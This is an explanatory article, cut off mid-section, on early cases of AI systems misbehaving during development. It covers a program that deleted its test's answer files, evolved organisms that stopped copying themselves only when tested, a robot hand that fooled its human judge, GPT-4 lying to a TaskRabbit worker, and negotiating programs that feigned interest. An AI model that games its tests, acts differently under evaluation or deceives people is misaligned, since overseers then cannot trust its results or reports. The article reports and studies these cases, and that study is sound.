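# Early cases of AI systems misbehaving during development, and why they did little harm

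## Which incidents count, and how they are known

Since the 1980s, developers building artificial intelligence (AI) systems have caught them doing things that nobody intended. Systems have passed tests without doing the task, exploited errors in simulators and edited their own time limits. These incidents did little damage, and the reasons matter when developers decide how much access to give a system whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

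GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, is a typical case. It makes many altered versions of a faulty program, runs them against a set of tests and breeds from the versions that do best. In one experiment, the correct answers were stored in text files. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that one version deleted those files when it ran, which left the test with nothing to compare, so it gave every version a perfect score even though the programs were still broken.

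### Objectives, incidents and reach

GenProg's developers wanted working programs, but they gave the computer a score. Most of the cases come from a similar gap between what developers want and the objective they set. An objective is the goal as developers write it down for a system, usually as something a computer can measure. An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate solutions, varies the copies at random and discards the worse ones. Its objective is a fitness function, the automatic score it uses to decide which candidates to copy and vary. GenProg's standard fitness function counts the tests that a program passes. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error, using a score called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

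Off-specification behaviour is behaviour that the developers did not intend, even if it satisfies the objective they wrote down. The specification here includes what the developers meant as well as what they wrote, so the deletion was off-specification even though it fully satisfied the written objective. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the written objective without doing what its developers wanted, or reward hacking if the objective is a training reward.

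Some off-specification behaviour involves no gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the AI Scientist, a 2024 system that wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments, once edited a script so that the script kept launching itself until it crashed. Plenty of surprising behaviour is within specification. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move so strange that professional players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was what the developers wanted.

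A development incident, then, is off-specification behaviour that people see while they are still building, training or testing a system, before they release it.

How much harm an incident can do depends on the system's reach, meaning everything its actions can change, including files, processes, networks, accounts, machines and people. Reach matters most for agents, which are AI systems that repeatedly take actions, such as running code, and see the results. An agent that plays a boat-racing game can only steer a boat on a screen, while one with a command line and a network connection can do much more, even if both have learned the same bad habit of chasing points.

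Developers limit a system's reach mainly by withholding permissions and by running it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program inside it can read, change or contact. A permission is a right, granted by the surrounding system, to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource, such as reading or deleting the files in a folder. The GenProg version that removed the answer files evidently had permission to delete them. If it had only been allowed to read them, it would have had to repair the program or exploit some other weakness in the test.

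### Bugs, failures after release and staged tests

People often file three other things under the same heading as development incidents. Each has a clear core and a blurred edge.

An ordinary software bug is a fault in code that somebody wrote, and it produces wrong results whether or not an algorithm is searching for a high score. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but the algorithm produced near-perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. When a force in the simulator was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero, so software that applied an enormous force appeared to put no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. The rollover alone was an ordinary bug. The case counts as a development incident because the fitness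 function rewarded the candidates that triggered the bug, so the algorithm kept them and bred from them.

A failure happens after release if the people the system was made for are already using it. The distinction between development and release is less clear when developers test on real equipment, as they did with a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnets. Martin Riedmiller and his colleagues, working with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center, used reinforcement learning to train a controller for the reactor's magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable, but partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's possible actions and retrained it. The case counts as a development incident because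 it happened during an experiment, while the people running it were watching. But the reactor was real and could have broken, unlike equipment in a simulation.

In a staged test, researchers set up a situation to see whether a system will misbehave. Dharna and colleagues leave nearly all such tests out of their collection. For example, they exclude a simulation in which a model told to act as a stock trader engaged in insider trading and then tried to cover it up. They prefer cases in which researchers came across the odd behaviour while studying something else. They acknowledge one exception, a well-known test of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

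In that test the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers without help. A website blocked it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, and a worker hired through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, solved the puzzle for it. According to the full report on the test, a researcher suggested hiring a worker, provided the TaskRabbit account and, because GPT-4 could not browse the web, did the clicking and typing. Press reports in 2023 wrongly presented the hiring as the model's own initiative. When the worker asked, half joking, whether they were dealing with a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, a lie nobody had proposed. The hiring was therefore part of the test's design, and only the lie might count as an incident. The case for counting it is weak, because the researchers had set up the test to see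 how the model would get past obstacles.

### Where "early" ends

Writers on the subject usually cite a case from about 1983 as the earliest. It involved Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering rules of thumb, in which one rule raised its own rating by taking credit for the successes of other rules. The early period runs from then to 2024. For most of it, a system in development could act on a simulator, a game, a passage of text or a folder of files. Once developers began routinely training agents with live tools and network connections, the same kinds of behaviour could affect things outside the experiment.

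The 2024 cutoff marks a change in ordinary practice, but it is approximate, and one could reasonably move it a year either way. There are exceptions on both sides. The tokamak controller ran on a real reactor before 2024, and GPT-4 had indirect internet access in 2023, through a researcher who acted on its behalf. Many systems trained since 2024 still act only within a game.

### Two collections of anecdotes

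Much of what is known about these incidents comes from the researchers who witnessed them. For a long time they told the stories to each other, in research groups and at conferences, and rarely wrote them down. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons for this. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprising result was usually a nuisance that distracted from the question under study. And by convention a paper reports the final, successful experiments as if the researchers had run no others, so a loophole that delayed someone's work by a month goes unreported.

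To collect the stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, who run evolutionary processes on computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind an accepted submission became a co-author. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) later published the collection under the same title in *Artificial Life*.

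"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" calls its collection of anecdotes fact-checked but describes no procedure for checking them. The main safeguards are that the people who ran the experiments signed their names to the accounts, and that most anecdotes also rest on an earlier technical paper, in some cases with a video. Where that support is missing, the reader has to trust somebody's memory. For example, one anecdote describes a noughts-and-crosses program that won many of its matches in a 1997 student competition by making its opponents crash. The collection cites papers on the program's learning method but none on the competition.

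The sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, appeared in August 2026. It covers machine learning in general and has 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, two of the three organisers of the first collection, worked on this one too. Dharna and colleagues again put out an open call, on social media and through their own networks, and approached people who had already told them a good story, sometimes over drinks at a conference. Anyone who knew of a case at second hand could send it in, with the name of someone who might give a first-hand account. This time Dharna and colleagues credited contributors by name instead of making them co-authors, and promised in the call to let them read the paper before it was final.

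The sourcing is easier to follow than in the first collection. Direct quotations are kept separate from the editors' prose, and an appendix gives the origin of every anecdote, counting 16 as new and 10 as taken from public interviews, blog posts and papers. Some of the 16 are only partly new. AlphaGo's strange move is included because a second member of the DeepMind team contributed his memories of the day, and parts of the AI Scientist story had been public since 2024. Cong Lu and Clune, who edited the collection, also helped to build the AI Scientist, so they know in detail what happened, but their account has had no independent check.

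Both groups set out to collect surprises, many of them welcome, so neither collection is a list of development incidents. The 2018 collection has 27 titled entries, some with more than one anecdote. Eleven concern badly specified fitness functions or exploited bugs. The other sixteen are about solutions that exceeded expectations and about parallels with biology, including evolved pictures that won an award at a university art show. The 2026 collection also includes successes, opening with superhuman play in Go and poker and closing with a discovery in quantum optics.

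Research papers and system cards give details that anecdotes leave out. A paper usually describes the set-up well enough for a reader to see why the behaviour was rewarded. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described an evolved circuit that was meant to generate a steady signal of its own but instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers. They explained that it scored well because the fitness function sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the stray signal looked stable over that time. In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities, the tests it went through and the risks that testers found. System cards can record behaviour that would never have made a research paper, and Dharna and colleagues relied on detailed reports from outside testers to correct the popular version of the CAPTCHA story. The weakness of system cards is that the company that wants to release the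 model decides what goes in.

### Why nobody can compute a rate

Calculating a rate of incidents requires the number of incidents and the number of experiments, and nobody has either. Even on the generous assumption that the 90 submissions of 2018 represent 90 incidents, the rate would be 0.9 per cent if there were 10,000 experiments and 0.0009 per cent if there were ten million. Researchers did not count the experiments in which nothing odd happened, so there is no way to tell which figure, if either, is right. The ratio of 32 to 90 does not help estimate the rate, since it reflects only how selective the editors were.

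It is also unclear what counts as one incident. One of the programs GenProg was evolving deleted the answer files, and every program in the population then received a perfect score. This could be counted as one incident or as one for each program.

The way the stories were collected also distorts the picture, in more than one direction. The call for the 2026 collection emphasised behaviour that "could be seen as unsafe", which would draw in more incidents and fewer ordinary successes, while researchers may be more willing to share a harmless story than a harmful one. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI. They may well be right, and they have more experience of such systems than most of their readers, but the anecdotes are not enough to establish either claim.

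The anecdotes can show that a given kind of behaviour is possible, how it came about and, often, what the developers did to stop it. They can also show that it recurs under different methods. In 2015 an evolutionary algorithm was used to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk without its feet touching the ground, and it found one in which the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Nine years later a different team, using reinforcement learning, got a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with almost no foot contact. Two such cases are decent evidence that the behaviour does not come from a quirk of one algorithm, but they don't show how many other robots walked normally.

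Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers in the field about how often they encounter surprises, but left this to future work. Such a survey would still depend on self-reports, but it would include researchers who had no surprises to report.

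## Evolved programs that exploited their tests and simulators

Many of the best-described early incidents come from evolutionary algorithms, which have so few parts that one can trace exactly where each incident began. Each cycle scores the candidates, selects the best, copies them and varies the copies. Karl Sims, who bred animated creatures in the early 1990s, typically worked with 300 at a time. The best 60 survived each round and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with the highest scorers producing the most offspring. Each run lasted 50 to 100 rounds.

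Selection uses only the score, and no one checks during the cycle whether a candidate did what the developer intended. If a random change raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the algorithm copies it as readily as a real improvement, and after a few rounds most of the population may carry it. Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole often takes a simpler design than doing the task, so random variation is likely to produce the exploit first.

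### Scores that measured the wrong thing

Sims's creatures had bodies made of connected blocks and a small control network that set the force at each joint. He wanted them to crawl, slither or walk across simulated ground, and he scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The winning creatures were tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

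Tall bodies scored well because they could cover ground by falling over. A rigid pole 20 metres tall has its centre 10 metres above its foot. If it topples without slipping, its centre lands 10 metres to one side. Over ten seconds, that is an average of one metre per second, about the speed of a slow walk. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, provided it hits the ground in time. Making a body taller is also simpler than evolving limbs that move in the right order, because it only requires changing a few numbers.

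The creatures could affect only their own simulated bodies and the ground under them. Sims fixed the problem by first running the simulation with friction and muscle forces switched off until each creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so that a tall creature had already fallen before he measured its speed.

Closing one loophole can expose another. Peter Krcah, using a different simulator, bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were reasonable, about 15 centimetres tall and able to jump about 7 centimetres. A few were tall towers that scored well without moving, because their centre of gravity started high. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, which gave a motionless tower no advantage. This time some runs produced a long thin pole with a few large blocks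 on top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air. According to the scores, these creatures jumped nearly ten times as high as the earlier ones. Lehman and colleagues report that Krcah discovered the trick by watching the creatures.

Software tests can fail in the same way. MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg, the program-repair system described earlier, on a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A test that also checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught the error.

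In another project, GenProg, the developers limited how much processor time a program could use so that faulty versions wouldn't run indefinitely. GenProg then evolved programs that slept forever. Sleeping takes almost no processor time, so these programs never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. Although they ran on a real computer, they did nothing worse than wait indefinitely.

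GenProg's creators regard the underlying weakness as unavoidable. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests as a partial specification, so it is always possible to write a program that passes them all and still fails at something they leave out. Program repair researchers call this overfitting, and they now commonly check a repair against extra tests that the repair system did not use, or against a human developer's fix.

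How much an overfitted repair matters depends on how it is used. GenProg's creators first expected to show its repairs to developers as suggestions, so a person would see each one before it took effect. In 2012 they also studied using GenProg without human review, with recorded traffic to a web server. When the server detected an attack it would pause, GenProg would write a repair, and the server would resume with the repaired code. One kind of repair closed the security hole but also disabled the replacement of single characters in text. It did little harm in that study, since the proportion of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Le Goues and colleagues conclude that deleting a function may sometimes be acceptable, for example when the vulnerability is severe and nobody is available to fix it. That seems right, but their result depended on what this server's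 visitors requested. The same repair could break a site that often used the missing function.

### Programs that changed what the score depended on

Unlike a falling creature, which leaves the scoring rule unchanged, the GenProg version that deleted the answer files altered what the rule relied on, and this changed other programs' scores too. After several uneventful generations, many perfect solutions suddenly appeared, and the developers inspected them by hand. The deletion also ruined the search, because selection can't favor any candidate when all of them score the same.

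The program deleted real files on the developers' computer, and they stayed deleted after it stopped. Lehman and colleagues mention no other losses. They say the developers fixed all three GenProg cases by either changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour, but don't specify which fix was used in each case. For the deleted files, a test that treated a missing file as a failure could have worked as well as a limit on permissions.

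Eurisko had far more access to its own scoring. Douglas Lenat built it at Stanford University to discover new concepts in subjects such as mathematics and circuit design, and new heuristics (rules of thumb) for finding more. Like an evolutionary algorithm, it varied its concepts and kept the useful ones, but heuristics chose most of the variations, which an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would have made at random. A heuristic could also work on other heuristics, or on itself.

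Eurisko gave each concept and heuristic a number from 0 to 1,000, called its worth, to record how useful it had been. The program once looked for analogies between an energy gun in a war game and other weapons, but little came of it, and the concept's worth dropped from 500 to 400. Eurisko also recorded the creator of each concept. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* recounts that at first every concept carried Lenat's name, but as the program worked on the war game, more and more carried the name of the heuristic that had produced them.

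One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat says in *EURISKO* (1983) that this excited him, and that at first he could not see what the rule was doing so well. He watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers without having discovered anything.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could change any safeguard he wrote into it. He eventually set aside a small body of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This limit on permissions dealt with a whole class of tricks, whereas a rule against H59 would have dealt with only one.

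Eurisko could still change other parts of itself, sometimes with worse effects. While studying Lisp, the programming language in which it was written, the program identified atoms, one of the language's basic kinds of data. It then overwrote information stored with them, which destroyed its own Lisp environment. Lenat says that once Eurisko could do this, it was hard to stop it from happening again. In another run, it produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko eliminated. This was lucky, as Lenat said, because no safeguard was involved.

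The damage Lenat describes was limited to Eurisko's own rules and the software that ran them. Eurisko usually ran overnight on one or more Xerox personal computers, and each morning Lenat went through the results and removed the heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable. A bad rule could therefore operate for about twelve hours before a person saw it.

Lenat welcomed some of the loopholes Eurisko found. In 1981 he entered a fleet it had helped to design in a national tournament of the spaceship war game Traveller. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so a ship still had enough crew to fight after the first hit. The fleet won, the organisers changed the rules for the following year, and a new Eurisko fleet won again. Lenat wanted to win the tournament,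 so this was within specification, even if the organisers might have preferred a more ordinary fleet. H59 was off-specification because it only had a good score, and Lenat wanted good heuristics.

### Errors in simulators

A fitness function may measure exactly what the developer wants and still give a false result if the simulated world behaves differently from the real one. Sims encountered this problem when he bred creatures to swim and scored their speed through simulated water.

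The first version of Sims's simulator calculated movement in small steps of time. It used Euler's method, the simplest approach, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well enough for slow movement, but errors can build up when movement is fast. Some of the swimmers rapidly twitched small parts of their bodies, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

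A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring has constant total energy, but a simulation using Euler's method wrongly multiplies that energy by 1 + (ωh)² at each step, where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by about 10 per cent over 1,000 steps. If the weight bounces ten times as fast, ωh is 0.1 and the energy grows about 21,000-fold in the same number of steps. The creatures' bodies were more complicated than a spring, but the example shows why a quick twitch could gain so much energy from an error that barely affected a slow stroke.

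When Sims bred creatures to jump, he found an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it knocked two corners of its body together in a certain way. He patched this error and another, and his published simulator used a more accurate method that estimated its own numerical error and shortened the time step when necessary. The creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

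Shortcuts that save computing time can cause similar problems. Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and evolution favoured robots with only a few. The lowest cells of these robots could sink into the ground during one long step before the simulator registered a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. In response, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step.

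In Robert Feldt's 1997 aircraft brake simulation, described earlier, an aircraft hooked a cable attached to two drums, and evolved software controlled the pressure on the drums. The software scored well because of a flaw in how the simulation calculated the force when the hook caught the cable, which made very large forces roll over to zero.

Feldt first looked for a mistake in his evolutionary algorithm and suspected the simulator only after finding none. Lehman and colleagues do not record how he repaired it. They call the error a floating-point overflow, but a number too large for the usual floating-point format, which computers use for numbers with fractions, becomes infinity. Rolling over to zero is typical of whole numbers, so the calculation may have converted one kind into the other. The evolved software controlled no real brake, and the experiment led Feldt to propose using evolution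 to find bugs in other software.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to use an evolutionary algorithm to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which had very low energy in the model but is physically impossible. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, but the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The algorithm affected only numbers in a model, though the failures took up the physicists' time and seem to have frustrated them.

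### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Evolved programs can also exploit how developers present a test. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. The networks that scored best had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last earned it a reward. They solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

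Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. These experiments usually have no fitness function, because the programs that copy themselves fastest become more common without anyone scoring them. Ofria's organisms could earn faster execution by performing certain tasks, and they could also evolve to withstand harmful mutations. He wanted to study only how they evolved to withstand mutations, so he had to make several attempts to stop mutations from making the organisms copy themselves faster.

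Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the system returned it to the population. Ofria expected the copying rate to stay level. It did for a while, but then began to rise.

He eventually found that he had been giving the mutants the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed because they appeared not to reproduce, and once back in the population they copied themselves faster than their parents had. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator. The organisms didn't need to understand the test for this to evolve. A mutant that was fast everywhere failed the test and was deleted, but one that happened to stop on the test inputs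 and was fast the rest of the time survived and left more copies.

Ofria next drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution that the organisms met in the ordinary environment, so they could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but the copying rate still rose. The organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped them up. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of skipping it during the test and so appearing no faster than its parent.

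Repeating the test would have made this harder but not impossible. If each trial were independent, an organism that performed the task half the time would pass all ten trials about once in 1,000 attempts, and one that performed it a tenth of the time would pass about a third of the time. The test also ran only after a mutation, so a mutant that passed by luck could make exact copies of itself that would not be tested.

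Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked how fast organisms copied themselves along each line of descent, and removed any organism as soon as it was about to outpace its ancestors. An organism could then avoid removal only by actually copying no faster than its ancestors, which was what he wanted.

Limiting the organisms' permissions would not have solved this problem, because they needed only the inputs that Ofria gave them and the ability to stop copying themselves, and the experiment depended on both. They did not alter the test, read its code or leave their own environment.

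### A move that crashed other players' programs

The program in the 1997 student competition had even less access to anything outside itself, yet it made other people's software fail. The competition was the final project of a graduate course that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin. Students wrote programs to play noughts and crosses on an infinite board, where the first to get five in a row won. They could use any technique, and most wrote conventional programs that searched through possible moves. One entry used an evolved neural network, which received the position on the board and produced the coordinates of its next move.

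The network used output units that grew exponentially so that it could cover a wide range of coordinates. With such a unit, an input of 7 gives a coordinate of about 1,100 and an input of 14 gives about 1.2 million, so a modest change inside the network could place a move very far away. Networks that made a distant move straight away won many of their games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

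If an opponent stored the board as a square and recorded every cell, including the empty ones, a move a million cells away would stretch the square to a million cells a side. At one byte per cell, those trillion cells would take about a terabyte of memory. An ordinary desktop computer at the time had a few tens of megabytes. With 32 megabytes for the board, the square had to stay under 6,000 cells a side, so a much nearer move would also have crashed the program.

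Sims's creatures, Feldt's brake and Ofria's organisms were harmless because they existed only in simulations. But GenProg deleted real files, and this player crashed programs that belonged to other people. It had no access to its opponents' code or computers and could only send them a pair of coordinates, but they ran out of real memory when they tried to store the move. The damage was slight because the only thing at stake was a match in a class project.

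Lehman and colleagues mention no fix. It is not clear that the player broke a rule, since an infinite board has room for a move at any distance. The organisers could have capped the distance, or the other students could have stored only the occupied cells, so that a move a million cells away took up no more memory than an adjacent one.

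## Game players and text generators that could only produce moves or words

The noughts-and-crosses player could send its opponents only a pair of coordinates. Many of the systems researchers trained between 2016 and 2019 had equally narrow outputs: a game's controls, the joints of a simulated body, or text. They exploited flaws in their scoring and simulators much as the evolved programs had. But some learned from human judgements, so their output went to people as well as to a computer.

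### Earning points in circles

Most players understand the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But they earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to maximise these points. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

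The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) later used the boat to illustrate a risk of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. These extra rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that the designers give every position a value and reward the agent only for changes in that value. If the value were the distance covered along the course, a boat would earn 50 points for moving forward 50 metres and lose them if it went back, so a circle would earn nothing,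 leaving aside the discount that reinforcement learning usually applies to later rewards. The CoastRunners score didn't deduct points when the boat went back. If each of the three targets in the lagoon were worth 100 points, every trip around it would add another 300.

Agents learned a similar trick in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 test based on the war game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, but some units had shields that grew back. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents passed up chances to destroy these units, let their shields recover and then shot the shields down again.

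In other StarCraft experiments, the agents scored well by leaving the area where they had control. The software then handed their units to the game's built-in computer player, which fought fairly well. The researchers saw the rewards rising and thought training was on course until they looked at what the agents were doing. They changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

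These agents could only make moves in a game. The StarCraft agents got another program to act for them, but that program could only play StarCraft too. Nobody had to intercept the boat's moves, because they had no effect outside the race, and OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in that setting. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues AI failures, labels the boat case "post-deployment", although OpenAI's account describes a training experiment.

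### Hide-and-seek in a faulty world

CoastRunners worked properly, but its score was a poor measure of racing. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents of 2019 also exploited errors in the simulated world. Baker and colleagues trained two teams in a physics simulator with walls, ramps and blocks that the agents could move or lock in place. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, and the hiders had a head start.

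In the first version the playing area had no edge. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going outside it. The teams then developed the kind of play the researchers had hoped for, with hiders using locked blocks to barricade themselves into rooms and seekers using ramps to get over the walls.

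Later the seekers learned to surf. A seeker would bring a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked, climb onto it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator moved an agent by applying a force directly to its body, even when it was off the ground, so a seeker could propel itself and the box together. A person standing on a crate could not do this, because they would have only the crate to push against. The hiders exploited a different error by pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall so that the seekers could no longer use it.

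These cases closely resemble the evolved swimmers that drew energy from a numerical error, and the agents had the same limits. They could move their own bodies and nearby objects, all of which existed only in the simulator. The researchers could change the simulator's rules when they disliked a result, as they did with the missing boundary.

An exploit that depends on a simulator's errors, such as surfing on a box, is also of little use outside the simulator. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a game-playing program inside a neural network that had learned to imitate Doom, a shooting game. The program found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing and extinguished fireballs as they formed. They pointed out that such a strategy fails in the actual game, usually because it relies on situations that the imitation gets wrong.

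### Learning from human judges

After the boat experiment, OpenAI suggested several ways to avoid faulty rewards. One was to have people evaluate what an agent did, and the company thought a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. It probably would have, since anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. But human evaluation has its own weakness, which Paul Christiano and his colleagues encountered in 2017 when they trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects.

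The hand at first moved at random. From time to time a person watched two video clips of it and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The researchers used these choices to work out a reward function, and the agent learned to maximise it. The system never checked directly whether the hand was holding anything.

The person saw the scene through a single camera, which gives a poor sense of depth, so a hand in front of a ball could look like a hand wrapped around it. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, which was much easier than grasping it. Like Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying themselves under test, the agent did not need a plan to deceive anybody.

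The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Video of the hand's movements had misled a person about the one thing they were there to assess. The harm was small because the person's answer was used only to train the agent, and nobody relied on the hand to pick anything up.

Human judges also contributed to odd results in a text experiment two years later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to summarise news articles and posts from Reddit, a discussion site. People picked the best of four summaries at a time. After 60,000 of these comparisons, the models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news.

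The judges preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles. The researchers thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better. They had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a judge in a hurry can easily check for copied sentences.

It is debatable how far this was a failure. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones accurate, compared with 6 of each from the original model. Copying had made the summaries more accurate, although it was not the skill the researchers had hoped to teach.

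### Facebook's negotiating programs

A program that communicates in words may stop writing sentences people can understand if its reward ignores the quality of the language. This happened in 2017 to programs that Mike Lewis and four colleagues at Facebook built to bargain in English, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Each program had to divide a set of books, hats and balls with its partner, and was given preferences for some items over others, according to Towards Data Science's *The truth behind Facebook AI inventing a new language*. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) reports that the accompanying dataset has 5,805 dialogues based on 2,236 scenarios.

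In some experiments, the programs began to use English words in ways that no English speaker would. One line quoted in many news stories begins "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and carries on repeating itself. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that there was "no reward to sticking to English language". The programs earned reward for the deals they made, so a garbled message earned as much as a proper sentence if it led to an equally good deal. The researchers had not intended this, because they wanted programs that could talk to people.

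Early coverage was fairly calm. In June 2017, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* reported that the researchers had adjusted their model because the programs were drifting away from human language. The fact-checking site BOOM later traced the more dramatic version to an article in the design magazine Co.Design that questioned whether researchers should let AI systems develop their own languages. Other outlets repeated the quotations and the strange dialogue. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* reported that the researchers had closed the project. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking in their own language* added that people had called the development "scary" and "exciting".

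Lewis rejected this account. Snopes, another fact-checking site, quotes him as saying, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He explained that in some experiments the programs weren't using English words as people do, so the team stopped those experiments and used additional techniques to get the behaviour it wanted. He added that if this counted as shutting down AI, every AI researcher was doing so whenever they stopped a job on a machine.

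The headlines therefore had some basis, since the researchers did stop some of their experiments. But the headlines wrongly reported that the whole project had been shut down, and nothing the researchers said suggests they were alarmed. The researchers' own explanation is also more plausible, because garbled English was useless for a project about negotiating with people.

The programs produced only text, which went to another program or, in some tests, to a person. A Facebook spokesperson told eWEEK that the system was experimental and not production software. The books and hats existed only as items in a bargaining exercise, so nobody lost property in a bad deal.

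The conversations that made sense may have given the press more reason to worry than the garbled ones. According to The Independent, the programs learned to feign interest in an item so that they could later appear to sacrifice it. eWEEK reports that people who negotiated with the programs could not tell they were dealing with software. A program that bargains this way can mislead someone in good English, whereas the garbled messages would have put any human partner on guard.

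### The reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write summaries and to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way, with a safeguard against drifting away from normal language. Each passage was 32 to 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model added 24 more, which is a sentence or so of text. Unlike some later language-model agents, it could not run code.

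Training had two stages. First, people read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Then they used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write continuations that the reward model scored highly. If x is the passage and y the continuation, the full objective was:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

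Here r is the learned preference score, and the rest is a penalty for drifting from the original model. The fraction divides π, the probability the model in training gives to the continuation, by ρ, the probability the original model gives to it. β scales the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model in training is about 22,000 times as likely as the original to write a continuation, the natural logarithm of the fraction is about 10 and the penalty is about 1.

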